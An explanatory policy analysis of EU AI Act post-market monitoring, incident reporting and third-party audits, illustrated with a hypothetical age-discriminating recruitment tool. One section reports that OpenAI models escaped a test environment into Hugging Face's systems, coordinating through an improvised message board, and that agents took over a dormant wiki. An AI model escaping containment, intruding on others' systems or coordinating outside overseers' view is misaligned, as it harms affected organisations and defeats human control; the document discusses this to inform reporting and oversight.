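The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before release. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, but the amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. According to the European Union's recitals, the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. However, two recruitment vendors may then measure discrimination differently, which makes it harder for an authority to compare them.

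### When the duties began to apply

Sources disagree about the start date. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 for both articles. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, says companies have more time to prepare for high-risk obligations, but duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

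The amended Article 113 supports the August date, at least formally. It sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so the postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. For AI in regulated products, the amendments brought the formal date forward, since the corresponding duties were originally due to start in August 2027.

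In practice, the two articles probably bind almost nobody yet, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The requirements that monitoring is meant to check are in Section 2, which is also postponed. Most plausibly, monitoring and reporting become effective duties on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for products.

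The exemption for older systems also covers reporting, so Article 73 would not require the vendor of an exempt ranking tool to report even proven discrimination.

### Indicators and alert thresholds

A harm category is too general to monitor directly. The provider has to turn it into an indicator, something it can measure repeatedly, and decide which value should trigger an investigation. For the ranking tool, the categories discussed earlier could produce these indicators:

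| Taxonomy category | Indicator | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AIAAIC-based) | Share of applicants over 50 who reach the top tenth of a ranking | Provider for rankings, employers for ages |
| Opportunity loss (AIAAIC-based) | Share of applicants over 50 who get an interview | Employers |
| Human or AI as the cause (MIT causal) | Changes in employers' settings; new versions of the model | Provider |
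| Overreliance (MIT domain) | How often recruiters open applications below the top tenth | Provider |
| None that fits | Complaints about anything else | Employers and provider |

Suppose the company keeps the threshold from its release test and investigates whenever fewer than 9.5% of applicants over 50 reach the top tenth. About 12,500 applicants over 50 go through the tool each quarter. If the tool treats equally suitable applicants equally, chance would cause a false alert about once in 16 years. If the true share fell to 9%, the next quarterly check would detect the change about 99% of the time.

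The same threshold works badly for a single employer, which has only about 310 applicants over 50 in a quarter. In any quarter, around 14 of the 40 employers would fall below 9.5% by chance. The company could instead check each employer once a year and investigate any that fell below 7.8%, which would produce fewer than one false alert in ten years across all 40. This check would almost certainly detect a fall to 5% at one employer, but it would detect a fall to 9% only about 4% of the time.

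No threshold avoids this trade-off, so the right one depends on the harm. If a medical device could kill somebody, one credible report should be enough to start an investigation. The company needs many applications to tell whether a small difference in rankings comes from a fault or from chance. Even then, an alert does not prove discrimination, since older applicants may have less of the experience a particular job requires.

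### What automated monitoring misses

Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers of large AI services monitor them in several layers. Fast filters screen user inputs and system outputs. Slower software then analyses the suspicious cases, and providers periodically review the logs for failures that the filters missed. People have to check the resulting alerts, and this work grows with the number of systems.

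These layers still miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services. The figure covers operational failures in one kind of service, so it does not apply directly to other systems or to harm in general. The share that depends on people may well be higher for discrimination, because a monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding but can detect unequal rankings only if somebody has told it which groups to compare.

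Human reports also miss harms in recruitment, because rejected applicants cannot see the rankings. The provider can partly make up for this by collecting complaints from all 40 employers and coding them with the same taxonomy. A single complaint from a disabled applicant looks like an isolated case to an employer, but if five employers each passed one on, the provider would have a reason to compare rankings for disabled applicants, a group it had not been monitoring.

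To find the cause later, the provider also needs records of the model version, the employer's settings, the applications and the rankings. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. Keeping these records reduces privacy, since the logs contain the personal data of people who may never have heard of the tool.

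### Reporting under Article 73

The duty to report begins when a high-risk system is involved in a serious incident, and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes near misses.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link can be indirect. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the Commission's example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a doctor acts on it. The Commission published the draft in September 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version.

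Providers normally send the report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. They send it to the Commission's AI Office instead if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. There are exceptions, such as for products under Annex I. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, as with medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights law.

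| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. An employer that waits two weeks to tell the provider could therefore leave it with little time to report. The provider may file an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

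The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could delay a repair while people are still being harmed. A provider can reduce this risk by saving a copy of the faulty version and switching off the affected function.

The authority must take appropriate measures, such as a recall or a sales ban, within seven days and must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. These bodies can request the documentation and, if it is insufficient, ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. A provider that breaches its reporting duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,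 whichever is higher, though lower caps apply to smaller companies.

### When the age-discrimination report becomes reportable

The newspaper's story about the ranking tool gives the provider a reason to investigate whether a serious incident occurred, but does not by itself establish that one did.

Suppose the provider checks a year of that employer's data and finds that 6% of applicants over 50 reached the top tenth, compared with 11.3% of younger ones. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The 6% rate is also below the yearly threshold of 7.8%, so the provider's own check would eventually have found the problem. Recruiters review the two groups and find them equally suitable, and the employer offers no justification for the difference.

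At this point, the provider should report. Unjustified age discrimination in recruitment breaches EU employment law, and the tool very probably contributed to it. The Commission's draft guidance lists discriminatory selection of applicants as an example, according to Latham & Watkins. The provider would probably have to report even if the employer's settings had caused the gap, because the tool would still have led to the breach indirectly.

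It is harder to say when the 15 days begin. A court might need years to decide whether the employer broke the law, so the deadline would be pointless if a provider counted as aware only after a ruling. But if the 15 days began with every allegation, providers would have to report many events that turn out to be harmless. A cautious provider would count from the day it read the newspaper and file an incomplete report if its investigation took longer than 15 days.

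The deadline could also be as short as two days if the incident counts as a widespread infringement, which the AI Act defines to include the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. A fault in the shared model that affected employers in three countries might qualify, but the Act does not make clear whether the provider or each employer would be committing the infringement in such a case.

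### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most prominent dispute about reporting so far concerns a general-purpose model, to which Article 73 does not apply. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into some of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was internally testing their cybersecurity skills. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and to the AI Office. A disclosure is not necessarily a formal report under Article 55. In a different case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

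The AI Office wanted more information about Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent a request for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

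Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, mainly because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that primarily drove the incident as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption covers such testing. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still apply to models that are never released publicly. Herbosch considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

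The Act's text partly supports each side. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the general-purpose rules if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that do not affect people's rights. A prototype that breaks into another company's systems may not meet those conditions. The research exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial meant to gather data on a system's intended purpose, and an escape probably does not fit that definition.

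Breaking into a company's servers is not one of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, so it counts only if it also causes, for example, serious harm to property or a breach of data protection law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI signed in 2025, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories may therefore have promised to report events that the Act does not clearly cover.

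OpenAI has also reported an event that may not have been serious enough to require a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes the company's formal report on agents that took over a dormant German wiki. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have fitted poorly with OpenAI's recent promise to disclose more. Voluntary reports are welcome, but the authorities cannot count on them from companies under less public scrutiny.

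### Reporting triggers in California and New York

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
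- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception of the developer by a model, under the conditions described earlier

Only the deception trigger clearly covers events that injure nobody. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, as far as is known, so it would probably have to qualify as deception under SB 53. A regulator would then have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, not merely escaped, and that the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

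Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of an incident but allows 72 hours to report. An earlier version of the act tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

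Neither law would apply to the ranking tool's provider, which builds an ordinary recruitment product. The EU requires reports on a much wider range of systems, but generally only after harm has occurred, while California and New York accept one kind of early warning from only a few developers.

### Report forms and public databases

A regulator could learn more from serious incident reports if it could combine them with the public databases. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission says it seeks alignment with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, but the existing forms serve different purposes.

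The Commission's draft template for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, which Latham & Watkins call extensive, has to support the legal steps in Article 73. An authority needs to know what kind of serious incident occurred, its likely causal link to the AI system, and what the provider has done about it.

The Commission published a separate template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models in November 2025, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to report the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved, the response and a root cause analysis.

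The OECD's 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents cover the incident and the harm, as well as the economic context, the data, the model and the system's task. They are meant to work across countries and sectors, so they do not follow the AI Act's legal categories.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET proposes that incident reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the entities and people affected, and the context. Unlike the AI Act, CSET would include near misses.

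The forms do not need to be identical, but an analyst could safely combine the records only if certain fields matched:

| Field | What must match | Problem if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product name and version | The same event appears twice, once from the press and once from the provider |
| Date and place | When and where the event happened, separate from when the provider learned of it | False trends and more duplicates |
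| Harm | A taxonomy code next to the AI Act's category | "Breach of fundamental rights" hides whether the harm was discrimination or loss of privacy |
| Status | Actual harm, potential harm or near miss | Totals mix injuries with narrow escapes |
| People affected | Group and number, with "unknown" as an option | One rejected applicant counts the same as 5,000 |
| Spread | Number of deployments affected | A fault in a shared model looks like one employer's problem |
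| Evidence | Who established each fact, and how firmly | Press allegations look as solid as an authority's findings |

Even perfectly matched reports would not automatically become public. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and ongoing investigations, among other things. Authorities could still publish shortened records with the harm code, the type of system and the number of people affected. California has chosen a similar compromise, with yearly summaries of anonymised incident information starting in 2027.

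### Near misses and the cost of reporting more

Near misses can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. According to Sidhu and colleagues, other high-risk fields collect them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable. Hennis points out that the AI Act never uses the term "near miss".

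The Hugging Face case is a good argument for paying attention to early signals. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the evaluation did not have to stop. A duty to report near misses might have brought in outsiders before the breach, but only if staff had recognised the alert as a near miss, and their decision to continue suggests they might not have.

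The main argument against wider reporting is that it would produce too many reports. With the quarterly 9.5% threshold for individual employers, the ranking tool would produce about 56 false alerts a year. If a hundred vendors had similar thresholds and had to report every alert, authorities would receive about 5,600 reports of false alerts a year. Inspectors would have less time to investigate real discrimination, and vendors would have a reason to set thresholds so low that they rarely got an alert.

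Companies also have good reasons to say little, because a report can lead to a recall, a fine or a civil claim. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but Article 73 contains no such statement for high-risk systems. Adding one would take little effort, though a rejected applicant's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

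Aviation has dealt with this reluctance by separating learning from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system that removes names before sharing reports. Pilots who report promptly can also avoid penalties for many unintentional violations. This approach would be harder to apply to AI. If only a few companies sell a type of recruitment software, a detailed report will identify the vendor even without its name. Immunity would also be much more controversial for a company that had profited from a discriminatory product than for a pilot who had misheard an instruction.

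Requiring providers to report every near miss would probably do more harm than good. Providers could instead record near misses in a common format as part of Article 72 monitoring and send the authority yearly totals by type of harm. They would report immediately only when luck alone prevented death or another irreversible harm, or when a system had escaped the controls meant to contain it. A small gap in the rankings would stay in the provider's files unless it grew or turned out to be unlawful, while an event like the one on 27 June would go to the regulator within days.

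## Third-party audits

The AI Act lets the provider of the ranking tool check its own work, and no outsider has to look at the rankings unless an authority opens an investigation. The Act requires an outside assessment for only a few kinds of high-risk system, so recruitment software will usually get an independent audit only if another law requires it or a customer asks for one.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessment

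Article 43 sets out who carries out the conformity assessment before release. The table follows the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
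| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if they need an outside assessment | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| Products under Annex I | Whoever the product law names, usually a notified body |

Whether a biometric system needs an outside check depends on technical standards. Standards for most of the high-risk requirements do not exist yet, so a company that sells emotion recognition software currently has to go to a notified body. Once the standards appear, a company that follows them can assess itself, so progress on standards may reduce independent checking.

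A notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system. Under Annex VII it can demand access to training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, during which it carries out periodic audits. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

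The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses by delegated act. It must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Incident records could help it judge prevention. If authorities kept finding discrimination in recruitment tools whose providers had declared them compliant, the Commission would have a reason to require notified bodies to assess such tools. It would also need to know whether a competent outsider would have found the faults before release, which it cannot learn from a count of incidents.

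The procedures for regulated products vary widely. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps them for each type of product. Many did not require an audit of the quality management system, which includes the provider's arrangements for monitoring after release. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, finished the article before the July amendments. The amended Article 43 adds an assessment of the quality management system and periodic audits, so it appears to close most of this gap.

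Another of their criticisms still applies. The third-party condition for the product route into the high-risk tier comes from product law, and lawmakers may have set it without considering the danger AI adds. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment. These can include custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, even where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Records of such deaths would support changing the product law, but they would not change the software's tier under the current rules.

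### Notified bodies after the 2026 amendments

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification* that a national authority must verify an organisation's competence, designate it, and notify the Commission and the other member states before the organisation can assess AI systems under the Act. Accreditation, a formal confirmation of technical competence by a national accreditation body, is the preferred evidence. The testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March that it was the first to receive accreditation for biometric systems under the AI Act. Accreditation is a step towards designation but does not by itself allow a company to issue certificates under the Act.

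It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated so far. The European Commission must keep a public list of them, according to *Article 35*, a page on its AI Act help site. Counts of accredited companies or of bodies notified under product laws would give a different number.

A shortage of auditors seems likely. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from the association of medical device notified bodies that too few organisations would be available to review AI devices. The association's members would benefit from easier designation, but the European Union also cites delays in setting up national assessment systems as a reason for the 2026 amendments.

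The amendments make designation simpler. An organisation seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application if the product law provides for one. An organisation designated under several product laws has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act. Notified bodies that already assess products may also assess the AI in them if an authority has checked certain aspects of their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

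According to the recitals, existing bodies should have this interim power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the high-risk rules for products do not start until 2 August 2028. A body still waiting for its designation in February 2028 might therefore lose this power six months before the rules begin. Article 43 itself contains no end date for the power, so the 18-month limit in the recitals may not be decisive.

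The AI Office is now responsible for third-party assessments of some systems, such as a biometric system built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Commission assigns these assessments to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. In most other cases, the provider chooses its own assessor.

Changes to product law can also reduce outside assessment. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that a planned reform of medical device law would reduce independent checks and create exemptions from the AI Act. The association has a commercial interest in the matter, since its members would lose business. However, if a reform drops third-party assessment for a type of device, AI in that device will generally also leave the high-risk tier unless its use is listed in Annex III.

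### The quality-management standard

On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, which specifies how a provider in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system for the purposes of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard gained its legal status on 14 October, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. This is why the European Parliament gives October as the publication date.

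It is not entirely clear how much legal protection the standard gives. For high-risk systems, the presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. A paragraph added in 2026 mentions a presumption of conformity for both sections, so the legislators probably expected the standard to provide one. The standard does not exempt biometric providers from outside assessment, because they would need standards for Section 2's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight.

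An audit of quality management is also mainly an audit of procedures. The ranking tool's provider could follow its complaints procedure every time and still sell a tool that disadvantages older applicants. An auditor can learn more by tracing ten real complaints from the employer's inbox to the provider's risk register. This would show whether anyone assessed them, since a written procedure does little good if nobody did.

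### Audits under other laws

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which governs hiring software, since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most often selected group. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The law does not cover age, so an audit could meet every requirement and still miss the ranking tool's fault.

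Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and three quarters of those about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

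*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found 18 published audits among 391 employers. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since many may not use tools that rank applicants, and each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. A regulator that waits for complaints therefore relies on applicants who cannot see the rankings to report employers who may consider themselves exempt.

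The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the platform meets all its duties under that law, including its duty to assess the risks its algorithms pose to fundamental rights and to children. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but must give the auditor access to its data and premises and publish the report. Auditors must not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year, and they may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. For AI systems that are part of such a platform, the recitals to the 2026 amendments describe these risk assessments and audits as the "first point of entry", so an AI Act inquiry would start from them.

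Audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models are mostly voluntary. In 2025, for example, the nonprofit METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had given METR a fuller version of the report than the public one. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models promise to use independent external evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds no qualified evaluator. Companies can still largely decide which questions outsiders may investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a brief test from a deep investigation.

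### Earlier proposals for using harm records

In 2022, Luciano Floridi and colleagues published capAI, a procedure for assessing AI systems under the draft AI Act. It covers five stages of a system's life, from design to retirement, and has a company produce an internal review, a summary for the EU database and an optional public scorecard. They drew on a collection of AI failures to develop it. In a related analysis of 106 cases, about half involved intrusions on privacy and about 30% involved bias.

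A collection like this helps an assessor ask about failures that have happened elsewhere, but bias in press coverage makes it a poor guide to how much time each subject deserves. Jacobs and colleagues point out that capAI also relies on an early draft of the Act. No published comparison appears to show that assessors who use capAI find more faults than those who do not.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They recommend that audits consider real-world harm, with standardised ways to report and respond to incidents, and directly involve people likely to be harmed. These recommendations come partly from practitioners' accounts of their own work, so they are better evidence of what auditors lack than of what would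 make audits effective.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) compares AI auditing with auditing in finance, environmental protection and health. It proposes a national incident reporting system, which would help auditors choose their targets, and an oversight body that could accredit auditors and manage their access. In New York, the employer or vendor commissions the audit and the law specifies what it must examine. Under the proposal, a cluster of complaints about one product could prompt an audit even if its vendor had not requested one.

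### Planning an audit of the ranking tool

Suppose the ranking tool's provider hires an auditor after the newspaper report. The allegation concerns applicants over 50, but the audit should cover more than age. The auditor would add sex after searching for other recruitment incidents and finding Amazon's abandoned tool, and might add disability after reading the provider's complaints file. If the provider insists on leaving disability out, the auditor should disclose this in the report, since readers may otherwise assume that the auditor found no problem there.

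The auditor then chooses incidents for comparison, searching separately for those with the same use, the same cause and the same affected group. The quality of the evidence varies. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which sells recruitment software, to proceed as a nationwide collective action. The case closely resembles the newspaper's allegation, but the court had not decided whether the software discriminated. The auditor can treat the claim as a reason to run a test, but not as a confirmed failure.

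Some incidents also suggest how to run the test. The iTutorGroup case came to light after a rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and was offered an interview. An auditor can do the same on a larger scale by submitting applications that are identical except for birth year, which ranges from 1960 to 2000. A sudden drop in score at one age may be due to a fixed rule, while a gradual decline would be more typical of a pattern learned from data, like the one at Amazon.

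How the auditor should sample depends on where the fault might be. A random sample of 4,000 of the year's 200,000 applications would include only about 100 from the employer in the newspaper, and about 25 of those would come from people over 50. The full sample is large enough to look for a fault in the shared model, but 100 applications are far too few to investigate one employer's settings, so the auditor should take a separate, larger sample from that employer. Small groups also need a separate, larger sample. If 2% of applicants were disabled, the random sample would include about 80 of them, and a gap of six percentage points in shortlisting would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The auditor would need roughly 300 disabled applicants to detect that gap four times out of five.

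During the document review, the auditor compares the list of incidents with the provider's technical file. The provider does not have to test for every incident, but it should be able to explain why it dismissed a failure that has already occurred in a similar product. The auditor should also check whether each test result is for the version on sale, because a good result for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's model.

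Auditors usually grade their findings, often as major or minor. A taxonomy encourages them to base the grade on harm. An unsigned test report and an unexplained drop in older applicants' scores may both breach the documentation rules, but only the drop could keep people from being hired. Since coders often disagree about severity, two auditors should grade the serious findings separately and record their reasons.

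After the provider corrects a fault, the auditor should repeat the original test and ask for monitoring data from the following months. If the test results improve but older applicants still get fewer interviews, the provider may have fixed only what the auditor measured.

### The result and what it means

Suppose the auditor draws the 4,000 applications at random, and employers have shortlisted 660 of them.

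| | Over 50 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Shortlisted | 120 | 540 |
| Selection rate | 12% | 18% |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. If older applicants had been shortlisted at the younger group's rate, 180 of them would have been shortlisted, 60 more than actually were.

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by the typical random variation for samples of this size:

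z = (0.18 − 0.12) / √(0.165 × 0.835 × (1/1,000 + 1/3,000)) ≈ 4.4

Here 0.165 is the selection rate for both groups together, and 0.835 is the share not selected. If age made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 100,000 samples. The 95% range for the ratio is about 0.55 to 0.80. The calculation assumes that the applications are independent, so the auditor should check whether a few people who applied for dozens of jobs account for much of the result.

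The ratio measures the size of the gap between the groups, while the z-score indicates whether chance could plausibly explain it. With 12 of 100 older applicants and 54 of 300 younger ones, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be only 1.4, which chance could easily produce. With all 200,000 applications, rates of 17.5% and 18% would give a z of about 2.5 even though the ratio was 0.97. An auditor who reported only statistical significance could therefore make a tiny difference look serious.

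Under a 1978 rule of thumb, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnic origin, and even for those categories it doesn't settle cases. EU law has no equivalent threshold.

The audit shows that older applicants did worse, but the tool may not be the reason. Suppose older people applied mostly for senior posts, which had more competition:

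| | Over 50 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Senior posts | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Junior posts | 40 of 200 (20%) | 480 of 2,400 (20%) |
| All posts | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 540 of 3,000 (18%) |

The totals match the audit exactly, yet within each type of post the two groups have the same chance of selection. The auditor therefore has to compare applicants for the same vacancies who have similar qualifications. Those qualifications need to be chosen carefully, because some apparent qualifications, such as an uninterrupted career, may themselves disadvantage one group.

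Recruiters are another possible cause, since they choose the shortlist after seeing the ranking. The auditor could take 500 real applications and make a second version of each, changing only details that suggest the applicant's age. If the older version ranked lower in 300 pairs and higher in 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the auditor would know that the tool reacts to clues about age. The test would not show how much of the six-point gap that reaction accounts for. Some altered applications may be implausible, such as one that combines 30 years of experience with a recent first degree.

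Even if the tool caused the gap, the employer may be able to justify it under the EU's employment equality directive if the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The audit could still matter a great deal in court, because once applicants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

### Payment and access

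Jacobs and colleagues note that many scholars criticise the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

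For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Rechecking a pollution reading is also easier than rechecking a judgement about fairness. Still, the results are a strong argument against letting a provider choose its own auditor.

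The AI Office's new role partly addresses this problem, since the Commission assigns the notified body even though the provider pays. A similar arrangement could work for recruitment software, with vendors paying into a common fund. Small vendors would object to the cost, and the fund would need enough qualified auditors to choose from.

Independence can also conflict with access. A researcher with no contract can publish an embarrassing result, but may be able to test the ranking tool only by sending employers fictitious applications. An auditor hired by the provider can see the scores and the training data, but may have signed an agreement that limits what it can publish. Notified bodies have legal rights of access, one of the main advantages of the Annex VII procedure. The provider of a self-assessed system does not have to give an independent auditor similar access, so an audit report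 should state what the auditor asked to see and did not get.

### Tests based on known incidents

A company that knows which incidents an auditor will use can prepare for those tests. Public audits of facial analysis software are an example. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and a follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group.

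The audit succeeded in that the products improved. The result also suggests that companies concentrate on the failures outsiders name them for. The follow-up used the same set of photographs, so it could not show how far the improvement extended to other images or other kinds of error.

Auditors can keep some test cases secret and spend part of the budget on tests that no past incident suggested. For the ranking tool, the auditor could select 300 rankings at random and have experienced recruiters look for anything odd. If they found nothing, problems they would recognise would probably affect no more than 1% of rankings. The auditor could also compare many groups that no complaint mentions. Testing 20 groups at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average, so any new gap would need a second test on fresh data. The gap for older applicants is large enough to stand out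 even among 20 comparisons.

Public records also rarely contain enough information to identify a cause, so an auditor who relies on the reported cause may test the wrong component. This is a serious limitation if the auditor uses the record to determine the cause, but much less so if the auditor uses it only to choose a test, because the test produces its own evidence.

Official incident reports could supply some of the missing detail, since providers have to investigate serious incidents. The AI Act does not expressly give notified bodies general access to those reports, but under medical device law they may read the incident reports on devices they have certified. The AI Act already requires notified bodies to share relevant negative results with others that assess the same types of system, and to keep what they learn confidential. Authorities could give accredited auditors of recruitment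 software similar access to incident reports, under the same duty of confidentiality.

Confidential access to the reports would help auditors design better tests, but outsiders could not check whether an auditor had understood the reports correctly. Auditors could therefore publish the tests they ran because of the reports, along with the results, and leave out other companies' names and technical details.
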